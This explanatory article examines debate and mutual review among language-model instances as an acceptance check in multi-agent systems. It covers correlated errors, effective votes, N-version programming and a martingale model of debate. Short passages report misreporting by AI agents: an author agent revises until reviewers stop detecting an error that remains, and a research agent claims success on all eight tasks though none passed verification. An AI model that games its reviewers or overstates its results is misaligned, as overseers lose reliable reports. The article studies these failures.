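# Debate between AI model instances as a check on intermediate results

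## What is debate between model instances, and how is it used to accept a result?

In debate between model instances, several running copies of a language model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over a few rounds. The program that runs them then takes the answer that all or most of them give. Researchers proposed this in 2023 to improve answers to arithmetic and exam questions. Developers of multi-agent systems, in which language models divide a long task and build on one another's work, now also use debate and related kinds of mutual review to decide whether one model's output is good enough for the others to rely on.

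A model instance is one running copy of a language model with its own context, the text it works from. Two instances may share the same weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds) and still give different answers, partly because their contexts differ and partly because the model picks its words with some randomness. An instance with its own task, and often tools such as web search, is usually called an agent.

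Suppose a group of agents is building an invoicing program. One agent writes a function that counts the working days between two dates, and a later step will use the count to decide when a customer owes a late fee. The function is a sub-result, an intermediate output that later steps rely on, like a lemma in a proof or a figure copied from a report. At the acceptance step, the system decides whether later steps may use the sub-result. In this example, three other instances must read and approve the function. They form the panel, the set of agents whose verdicts the system combines. A panel is homogeneous if all its members are copies of one model and heterogeneous if they come from different models.

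Now suppose the function has a bug. The specification counts both the first and the last day, so Monday to Friday of one week should come to five, but the code leaves out the last day and returns four. The program doesn't crash, but late fees start a day late.

### Why a chain of steps needs checks along the way

Small risks of error add up over a long task. Suppose a task has twenty steps, each right 95% of the time, and the final product needs every step. If errors are independent, the product is right with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. To raise that to 90%, each step would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

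An acceptance step is meant to catch the remaining 5% of sub-results that are wrong. Let $c$ be the share of these that the panel catches, and suppose the system repairs every error caught. Each step then passes on an error with probability $0.05(1-c)$, and the chain succeeds with probability $(1-0.05(1-c))^{20}$. If the panel catches 80% of errors, the chain's chance of success rises from 36% to 82%, but if it catches only 20%, the chance rises to 44%. This leaves out good results that the panel wrongly rejects, which waste time and may lead the author to break working code. The panel's rate of agreement does not measure $c$, since three reviewers who approve everything always agree but have a $c$ of zero.

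Assuming that steps fail independently is a simplification. If one misreading of the specification tends to spoil many steps at once, the failures are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs finish without errors, up to 95% if all twenty steps always fail or succeed together. Real chains may also have later tests that catch early errors. But an error that nobody catches spreads to later steps. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research with language models, describes how later agents use an unsupported claim from an early step as a premise simply because a previous agent produced it. After several rounds of fluent reuse, the claim's origin is hard to trace.

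### How a consensus debate runs

A consensus debate begins with round 0, the only round in which the instances answer independently. In the invoicing example, instances A and B approve the function. Instance C rejects it, explaining that it returns four for Monday to Friday.

In the exchange that follows, the system copies each instance's answer, usually with its reasoning, into the contexts of the other two. The instances do not interrupt or cross-examine each other. Each is told to answer again in light of what the others wrote, and this new answer is the revision. A may recount the sample week, find that C is right and switch to rejection. C may instead read two approvals and drop its objection. The final tally looks the same either way, with three matching verdicts.

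The instances keep exchanging and revising their responses until a stopping rule ends the debate. The debate may stop once all instances agree, but it also needs a limit in case they keep disagreeing. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found a fixed cap on rounds in almost every paper reviewed. In some systems, each agent leaves the discussion as soon as it has given the same answer twice.

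The system then has to turn the last round's answers into a decision. Tillmann sorts the usual methods into majority vote, a judge and consensus. Because papers often confuse consensus with a majority, Tillmann reserves the word for cases where no agent disagrees or, preferably, where every agent explicitly agrees. If A and B still approve at the end and C still objects, a majority rule accepts the function and a unanimity rule holds it back. A unanimity rule does not help if C has dropped a correct objection, because all the agents then give the same wrong answer, an outcome called wrong unanimity.

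The types of error change after the first exchange. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, classified the faults in 3,211 debates that had ended in a wrong answer, on tasks from medical questions to coding. In round 0, agents typically made individual errors, such as a slip in reasoning or a wrong framing of the question. Once the agents had seen one another's answers, those errors became rarer and faults in how the group reached agreement became more common. In later rounds, agents more often failed to repair an earlier mistake. Language models labelled the faults, though their labels matched human ones fairly well on a sample of 200.

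Other methods use one or more instances but differ in what each instance sees and who decides. A plain vote counts the answers from round 0, so the invoicing function passes two to one despite its bug. A single reviewer takes even less compute, but the result then depends on whether the system happened to ask A or C. In adversarial debate, the system assigns one agent to argue for the function and another to argue against it, and a separate judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this form in 2018, with humans as the judges. A debater in consensus debate has no assigned side, may change position at any time, and helps make the decision.

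### The original protocol and its results

The consensus form of debate comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. They had several copies of one model each solve a problem alone, then showed each copy the others' responses and asked for an updated answer. The method needs no access to the model's internals and uses nearly the same wording for every task, though the wording has some effect. The copies agreed quickly when the prompt asked them to update their answers based on the other agents' opinions. When it presented those opinions only as "additional advice", the copies kept their own answers longer and the debates ended in better answers.

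In one of their illustrations, two instances count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance correctly found 595. The other set up its equation wrongly and arrived at 225 by trial and error. After the first exchange, the second instance had the right number of rubies but the wrong number of emeralds, for a total of 560. After another exchange, it answered 595. The debate corrected the error, but the last reply contained no new calculation, only a statement of agreement with the other agent. An instance that gave up a right answer for a wrong one could have written the same sentence.

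The main experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo, a model of early 2023, with three instances and two rounds. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths | Biographies | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instance | 67.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| One instance criticising its own answer | 72.1 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 57.7 |
| Majority vote | 69.0 | 81.0 | not tested | not tested |
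| Debate | 81.8 | 85.0 | 73.8 | 71.1 |

Each of the two mathematical tasks had 100 problems, so most of these scores have a standard error of around four points. Debate's lead over a vote is fairly solid in arithmetic but could be luck in grade-school maths. Debate also uses more computation than a vote among the same three instances, because every debater answers again in each round. Du and colleagues left the vote out of the factual tasks because, they said, individual responses are hard to compare. That is true of free-text biographies, but it is an odd reason to omit the vote for MMLU, where the answer is one of four letters.

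They also reported that debate sometimes reached the right answer when every instance had started with a wrong one. A vote on the initial answers could not have done this, and it shows that debate can do more than spread a correct answer one instance already has. In a separate test, they had two different models debate, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Together the models solved 17 of 20 problems, while ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Bard alone solved 11, though 20 problems are too few to support a strong conclusion.

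Du and colleagues also found that debates nearly always converged, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the instances would then confidently affirm was correct and consistent with all the others. They described the models as rather "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on human feedback. Asking an instance how sure it was did not help, since it reported high confidence in nearly everything. However, an instance was hard to persuade to abandon an answer that all copies had given independently, and they suggested that ease of persuasion might measure confidence better than a direct question.

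### Debate and mutual review in working systems

Unlike a benchmark, a multi-agent system has no answer key, so it needs another way to decide whether to accept a result. Published accounts of such systems describe quite different methods.

Google's AI co-mathematician comes closest to the invoicing example. It is a workbench for mathematicians in which a coordinating agent assigns parts of a project to other agents. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that an agent cannot mark its code as finished until the code's tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts both the code and the expected values in the tests. If the reviewer did not check the expected values, whoever wrote the working-days function could add a test that expects four, and the test would pass.

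For written reports, several reviewer agents examine the draft, the author revises it, and the same reviewers examine it again. This repeats until all of them approve. If the process stalls, the agent in charge can escalate, and the user then sees the report with a warning that it may contain unresolved issues. Strictly, this is mutual review rather than consensus debate, because the reviewers judge a document instead of each answering the question, but acceptance still requires unanimity among the models.

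The co-mathematician relies on checks outside those models more for some sub-results than for others. It runs code, and its reviewers can look up references and compare a report with the output of programs. Proofs have no comparable support. They are written in informal mathematical prose that no proof-checking program can verify, so a proof is accepted when the reviewer agents find no remaining fault. Zheng and colleagues report that an author agent with an argument it cannot repair sometimes keeps revising until the reviewers no longer detect the error, even though it remains. They call this "false consensus" and consider it relatively rare. Author and reviewers can also fail to agree, revising endlessly while the reasoning gets worse.

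Results that the same process rejects can also be useful. When the mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem in group theory, it returned a proof that it had marked as incorrect because a reviewer agent had found a gap. Lackenby read the objection and saw how to fill the gap, which solved the problem. The system also answered 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, a record at the time, while the underlying model scored 19%. This gain cannot be attributed to review alone, because Zheng and colleagues credit parallel lines of work, enforced review and better tools together, and the system also ran without the usual limit on how much text a model may generate.

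Scientific hypotheses are a harder case because the evidence that would settle them does not exist yet, so Google's Co-Scientist ranks them instead of giving a verdict on each. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent generates biomedical hypotheses, another criticises them as a peer reviewer would, and a Ranking agent compares them in pairs. A simulated scientific debate decides each pairing, and the results determine each hypothesis's rating under Elo, the points system used in chess, in which a win against a highly rated opponent counts for more. The system refines highly rated hypotheses further and places them near the top of the list that human experts see.

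The process draws on outside material through web search. When Gottweis and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately, they found that search kept the reviewing agent from letting through hypotheses that looked new but were implausible. The debate prompt improved the rankings and reduced the influence of the order in which the two candidates appeared. The rating is still the system's own assessment, and they state that it does not rest on independent ground truth. Full acceptance comes later, outside the system. For a form of leukaemia, oncologists reviewed the thirty top-ranked drug candidates and chose among them, and the laboratory tested five, of which three inhibited the cancer cells. Because experts had filtered the list before testing, the hit rate reflects their choices as much as the tournament's rankings.

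Two newer research systems use debate at the same early stage. *TianJi* (2026) is an AI meteorologist in which researcher agents argue over hypotheses for several rounds before a chief scientist agent picks the final one. The system retrieves titles and abstracts of relevant papers beforehand to inform the proposals, and a separate part of it handles verification afterwards. In BLAZE, the system in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), agents with the profiles of different scholars challenge and refine an idea together. They produce a hypothesis along with the objections to it, the limits of its evidence and an evaluation plan that a machine can carry out. Recording the objections, rather than only that the panel agreed, is sensible because a later check could use them.

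Software companies apply mutual review at much larger volume. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that has handled tens of thousands of merge requests (proposals to change shared code). Up to seven reviewer agents each look at one aspect, such as security or performance. A coordinator agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are, and posts a single review, which can approve or block the change. In Tillmann's terms, the coordinator is a judge, and its estimate of severity triggers the decision. One reviewer checks the code against a fixed standard, the company's written engineering rules.

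Danjou, an engineer, describes a more modest use of the panel in *Agents Write My Code. Agents Review It. I Referee*. A swarm of agents attacks every change from different directions, but Danjou doesn't trust any single agent because they all share a base model and therefore its blind spots. The swarm cannot approve a change. A single objection triggers a second look, and the final decision rests on fixed checks that Danjou wrote and read personally, plus a last human review. This would have prevented the mistake in the invoicing example, because C's objection at round 0 would have gone to a person and A and B could not have outvoted it.

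Ding and colleagues trace the now common belief that models can check one another's output to the debate protocol of 2023. They are sceptical of this belief because agents sampled from one model may all find the same false claim plausible. Their survey ranks the ways of verifying a claim in eight tiers. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by executable tests and by physical experiments or simulators. Signals that pass between agents are in the seventh tier, just above a model's judgement of its own output.

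They also examined what 24 working systems make public. Code is available for 83% of them, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to repeat a run. A method for checking that a result is new is also reported for only 38%, though the coders agreed less on this item than on code release. Nine of the systems are claimed to close the whole loop from hypothesis to result. Seven of these relied on a mechanical check to close it, and one relied on its authors' word. The ninth, which predates language-model agents, validated its results by physical experiment inside the loop.

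Newer systems increasingly add a simulator or a store of evidence that the generating model did not write. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that developers have noticed the problem. To show what can happen without either, they cite a 2025 audit of a research agent that ran on prompts alone. The agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, but none had passed verification.

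## Do several model instances make independent mistakes?

A panel of model instances is more useful than a single reviewer only if its members tend to miss different things. If all three instances overlook the same bug in an invoicing function, the second and third approvals add nothing to the first. Researchers can measure how often instances make the same mistake by comparing their answers at round 0, before any exchange, with an answer key.

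### Condorcet's theorem and shared errors

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters' errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Errors are independent when one voter's being wrong makes another voter no more or less likely to be wrong.

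Take three independent voters, each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

If three voters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such voters, it is right 98.0% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, the majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. For example, three independent voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

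Failures of the second condition are harder to notice. Suppose that all voters get the same one question in ten wrong and err independently on the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall. Three voters now reach 86.9%, only slightly below the 89.6% they would reach if all their errors were independent. But nine voters reach 89.9% instead of 98.0%, and no number of voters can exceed 90%. A theorem in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) generalizes this limit. If every pair of models has the same correlation, adding models can lower the probability of error only to a fixed level above zero.

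### Error correlation and effective votes

To measure how far two voters share their errors, write down a 1 for each question a voter gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right. The error correlation $\varphi$ is the ordinary correlation between two such lists. If both voters have error rate $e$, then

$$\varphi = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e^2}{e(1-e)}$$

The coefficient $\varphi$ is 0 if the voters fail together no more often than by chance, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. In the example with the trap, two voters are both wrong on 11.1% of questions, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, so $\varphi$ is 0.44.

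The number of effective votes translates this correlation into a panel size. If single votes have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $k$ correlated votes has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{k}(1+(k-1)\varphi)$, while the average of $n$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for survey samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

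For nine voters with an average error correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent voters is $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$. Adding voters with the same correlation cannot raise it above $1/0.391 \approx 2.56$.

The formula measures how much the votes repeat one another, not how accurate they are. A panel of weak judges can have a larger number of effective votes than a panel of strong ones and still be wrong more often.

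### Nine judges from seven model families

The values 9 and 0.391 come from an experiment in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli gave the same 3,000 items to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The items came equally from three language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two hypotheses. Each item already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as the right answer.

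The judges worked separately. There was no debate, so the results leave out whatever independence debaters lose once they read one another's answers.

To work out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses one label with another on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated nine independent votes per item at those rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
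|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective votes, nine models | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Effective votes, ten simulated humans | 5.79 | 4.78 | 4.03 |

On MNLI the panel scored 22 points below the prediction, and its lead over the best judge is within noise. On the other two datasets the best judge beat the panel. Identifying the best judge requires an answer key, though, and on MNLI the panel's vote was more accurate than picking one of the nine judges at random, which would average 67.5%.

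The unanimous verdicts are the most relevant to an acceptance step. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them. This is an accuracy of 90.9%, compared with about 99.99% if the judges' errors were independent. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same label. The simulation of independent judges produced less than one item on which every judge was wrong.

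Kohli tried several ways to recover the missing votes. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction for independent judges, even with weights set from the answer key. A method that weighted judges by their correlations did better on one dataset but worse than a plain majority vote on another.

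Some of these shared errors are debatable. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average about 35% of the annotators agreed with the panel. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

The gap between people and models is probably smaller than the table shows. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100 instead of following the same ten annotators across the dataset. And because the human majority defines the right answer, a misconception that most people share never counts as a human error.

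### When two models are wrong, do they give the same wrong answer?

The error correlation only measures whether two models both failed, not whether they gave the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the disagreement may prompt a closer look, but identical wrong answers look like confirmation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often models give the same wrong answer. On Helm, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random picks. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some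 wrong options are more tempting than others, but shared errors mislead a panel of models just as much whatever their cause.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about seven points more often on HuggingFace and two points more often on Helm. A shared architecture added about eight points on HuggingFace, the only one of the two with architecture data. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies and architectures. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, so a developer who paired them for diversity would have got almost none. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

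They also had models mark other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, often by more when the judge and the model came from the same company, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it marks will accept the mistake as correct. Likewise, an instance reviewing another instance's function has no reason to object to the missing last day if it would have left it out too.

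*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a more extreme result on legal questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models some of those right answers will have been lucky guesses. Voting also provides no way to identify which answer is right.

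### Does mixing models restore independence?

Copies of a single model make strongly correlated mistakes. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. Five copies of one model were worth between 1.06 and 1.40 effective votes, depending on the model, and thirty copies were worth at most 1.53.

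Copies of a model can make the same mistake even though they don't influence one another at round 0. Each copy draws its answer from the same distribution, so a large vote finds the answer that the model gives most often. Voting removes occasional slips if that answer is right, but extra copies make the wrong result more certain if it isn't. A calculation based on this account matched the accuracy of actual votes to within half a point on average.

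Raising the number of copies from two to thirty improved accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark. This probably understates how much voting can help, because the prompts asked for the answer before any reasoning, which makes the copies less likely to differ. Two of the models reasoned first anyway, and for them, going from one copy to thirty added 7.2 and 2.8 points. In one model, more randomness reduced the error correlation but did not improve the vote, because it only added different wrong answers.

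Another way to make copies differ is to tell each to use a different approach. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics, with instructions such as "start from small cases" or "work backwards". Changing the prompt never shifted the score by more than about two points, while switching to a larger model from the same family raised it by eight.

Panels of different models make more independent mistakes than panels of copies, but their mistakes are still far from independent. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the best mixed pool of five models was equivalent to 2.01 effective votes, and a pool of five similar-sized small models to 1.58. The best pool scored 83.2%, which was 22 points above the average of its members but below the 86.8% of its strongest member. All the models had at most 20 billion parameters, making them much smaller than frontier models.

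*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared three kinds of panel of the same size. The average error correlation was 0.68 for one model sampled repeatedly, 0.52 for different models of one family and 0.47 for models of different families. At these correlations, a panel of five has about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 effective votes, respectively. Most of the increase came from replacing repeated samples with different models of one family, and relatively little from using different families. On problems from AIME-2024, a mathematics competition, a panel of different models was 12 to 17 points more accurate than repeated samples from models of matched accuracy. With equally strong frontier models, this accuracy gain almost disappeared on AIME-2025 and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

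Other measurements on strong models also suggest that using different providers does little to reduce shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), frontier models judged which of two responses was better on the RewardBench benchmark. Judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini judges. In Kohli's panel, two models of the same family were only slightly more correlated than two of different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, a lower figure than for the original nine judges.

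Strong models may look more alike partly because of how researchers measure them. As accuracy rises, more of the remaining errors come from very hard questions and from questions whose answer key is wrong. Models that all reject a wrong key are all marked wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a clear case of this in a benchmark of rough numerical estimates, where some reference values were absurd. Once they removed the suspicious items, the average correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41, which is still considerable.

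On the same benchmark, mixing models helped most when they gave estimates that could be averaged. The average estimate from five small models by different developers was more accurate than the estimates of the best of the five, because an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low. Errors can't cancel this way when models vote on whether a patch is correct.

Adding judges that are more independent can also lower a panel's accuracy if they are weaker. On RewardBench, a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok judges was right on 93.3% of pairs, but adding open-weight judges that were more independent but weaker reduced this to 91.5%. Among small models, *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best jury of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. The number of effective votes stays low even in large and varied panels. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that 17 vision-language models from eight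 families amounted to between 2.5 and 3.6 effective votes, and in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software amounted to about 1.6.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming. In this method, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. The engineers hoped that different teams would make different mistakes.

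Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two American universities. Working separately, each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of those inputs.

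But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and every common fault that Knight and Leveson had examined affected versions from both universities. One common fault came from students who tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees.

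Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and trip up different people in the same way, or that tests tend to catch unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. They did not blame the specification, since earlier use had already cleared it of ambiguities. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused their critics of misdescribing it. Their original claim concerned a single application, and they concluded only that the method may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it is useless.

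Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They asked 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to implement the original specification in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests, and 27 of those then made no errors on a million inputs. Even so, the programs had 429 coincident failures, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

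Failures overlapped even between programs from different coding tools. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of pairs from different tools and 65% of pairs from the same tool.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program is about 173. Voting in threes protects well against one unusually poor program, but the worst groups still failed 419 times because two of their members shared the same faults. Likewise, the invoicing panel can correct one instance's slip in counting, but not if two of the three habitually leave out the last day.

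Other tests on generated code are less encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Combining different models worked better than combining outputs of one, but no combination beat the best single model. Voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) found that choosing the solution closest to the consensus often discarded correct ones, especially on problems that only some of the models could solve.

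## Is a debated answer right more often than a plain vote?

The later rounds of a consensus debate are worth their extra computation only if the final answer is right more often than the majority answer at round 0. Du and colleagues compared debate with a plain vote in mathematics, and other researchers have since compared the two on many more tasks. Neither method is consistently more accurate, and most of the differences are small.

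### Voting before and after a debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five copies of one model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, choosing how a passage continues, common sense, and picking the better of two chatbot responses. They took a majority vote before the debate (round 0) and again after two, three and five rounds. They tried three layouts: each copy read all the others' answers, each read only some of them, or a central agent merged the answers in every round. The table gives the average percentages of correct answers.

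| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote before any debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| All read all, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| All read all, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Each reads some, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Each reads some, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

The vote had a higher average than any of the nine combinations of debate layout and length on both models, although debate used far more computation. Longer debates mostly did worse than shorter ones.

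The Qwen result depends heavily on one benchmark. In arithmetic, the vote scored 99%, while the debate variant with the best overall average scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks together, the two were nearly level, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. With Llama, the vote led more broadly, beating the best debate variant on six of the seven benchmarks. Each benchmark had only 100 to 300 questions, so a gap of two or three points on any one means little.

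Du and colleagues had found the opposite in arithmetic, where debate clearly beat voting. Voting raised their model's accuracy by only two points, but it raised Qwen's from 81% to 99%. Voting helps most when the copies' wrong answers differ from one another, as Qwen's evidently did in arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The vote and the best debate tied on continuing passages and were within half a point of each other in school maths. The researchers also gave the copies different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer. Debate then led in medicine by 84.2% to 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272, but the vote still led in school maths by 93.7% to 89.0%.

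### The martingale theorem

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate. Each agent has a tally for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's tally for every peer that gave it. The tallies are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding the counts is the Bayesian update.

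Suppose an agent has a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its chance of being right is 3/5, or 0.6. It reads the answers of two peers, each of which is also right with probability 0.6. On average, 1.2 of the two peers are right, and the total tally rises from 5 to 7. The agent's expected new chance of being right is

$$\frac{3 + 1.2}{7} = \frac{4.2}{7} = 0.6$$

The agent's chance of being right changes in any single debate. If its two peers answer independently, both are right 36% of the time, which raises the agent's chance from 0.6 to 5/7, or about 0.71. Exactly one is right 48% of the time, which lowers it to 0.57, and neither is right 16% of the time, which lowers it to 0.43. The average of these three chances, weighted by how often each case occurs, is again 0.6.

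The same result holds for numbers other than 3 and 2. If an agent with total tally $S$ and chance $p$ of being right reads $n$ peers with the same chance, its expected new chance is $(Sp + np)/(S+n) = p$. Mathematicians call a process a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. The same step applies in every round, so the average chance after five rounds equals the chance at round 0.

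The theorem requires an agent's peers to be, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. Copies of one model that all read one another meet this condition. The peers' errors need not be independent, because correlation changes how often both peers are right together but not the average number that are right.

Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the right answer is the one each agent is most likely to give. This extends Condorcet's theorem to cases where each agent is less than 50% likely to be right. But their bound applies only to fairly large groups. If there are two possible answers and each agent has a 60% chance of giving the right one, the group must have more than fifty agents.

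The martingale theorem is about each agent's chance of being right, but a system acts on the group's answer. This difference helps explain why debate can do worse than a vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. Debate leaves each agent at 60% on average but brings their answers closer together. If they end in complete agreement, the group is also right only 60% of the time.

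Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed essentially flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. Qwen's arithmetic scores fit the theorem less well. After two rounds the group was about as accurate as a single agent, but after five its accuracy had fallen to 67%, well below the single agent's 81%. A drop that large would be unlikely if debate left accuracy unchanged on average, so the exchange probably did some harm.

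### What the theorem leaves out

The main objection is that the model counts answers and leaves out arguments. In the invoicing example, C's demonstration of the bug would carry no more weight than an approval from A with no reasons given. If agents can tell a sound argument from a weak one, right answers should spread more easily than wrong ones, and average accuracy should rise. The theorem cannot rule this out, because the model assumes that only the count matters.

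Choi and colleagues have a more general result for agents that begin with different beliefs. A single agent's expected belief can then change during the debate, but a group-wide quantity they call "collective intelligence" still stays constant on average. This removes the requirement that agents be identical, which is separate from the restriction on arguments. For free text, they suggest replacing the count of identical answers with a measure of how similar the responses are. This still measures agreement, and two unsound responses can be similar.

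The paper also tests debates in which right answers do have an advantage. In one experiment, an agent that had given the right answer could no longer change it. After five rounds, accuracy in formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary debate. This method needs the answer key, so no working system could use it, but it shows how much a debate could gain if agents kept their right answers. Two more practical versions drew agents toward the majority's answer. Both improved on ordinary debate, but at best they averaged about 76% on Qwen, slightly below the plain vote.

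### Conditions under which debate amplifies a right answer

A different model leads Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, to the opposite conclusion. They treat each response as evidence about how to understand the task. A possible understanding is a latent concept, written $\theta$, and exactly one concept is true. After reading the task $x$ and the responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, an agent updates its belief in each concept by Bayes' rule:

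$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\, P(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

A response now counts for more if it is much more probable under one concept than under the others. Suppose a fourth instance with no opinion about the invoicing function reads the three reviews. Each bare approval is twice as probable if the function is right as if it is wrong. C's worked example is ten times as probable if the function is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the function is wrong are then $10/(2 \times 2)$, or 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of 71%. The counting model would favour approval, because two of the three reviews approve.

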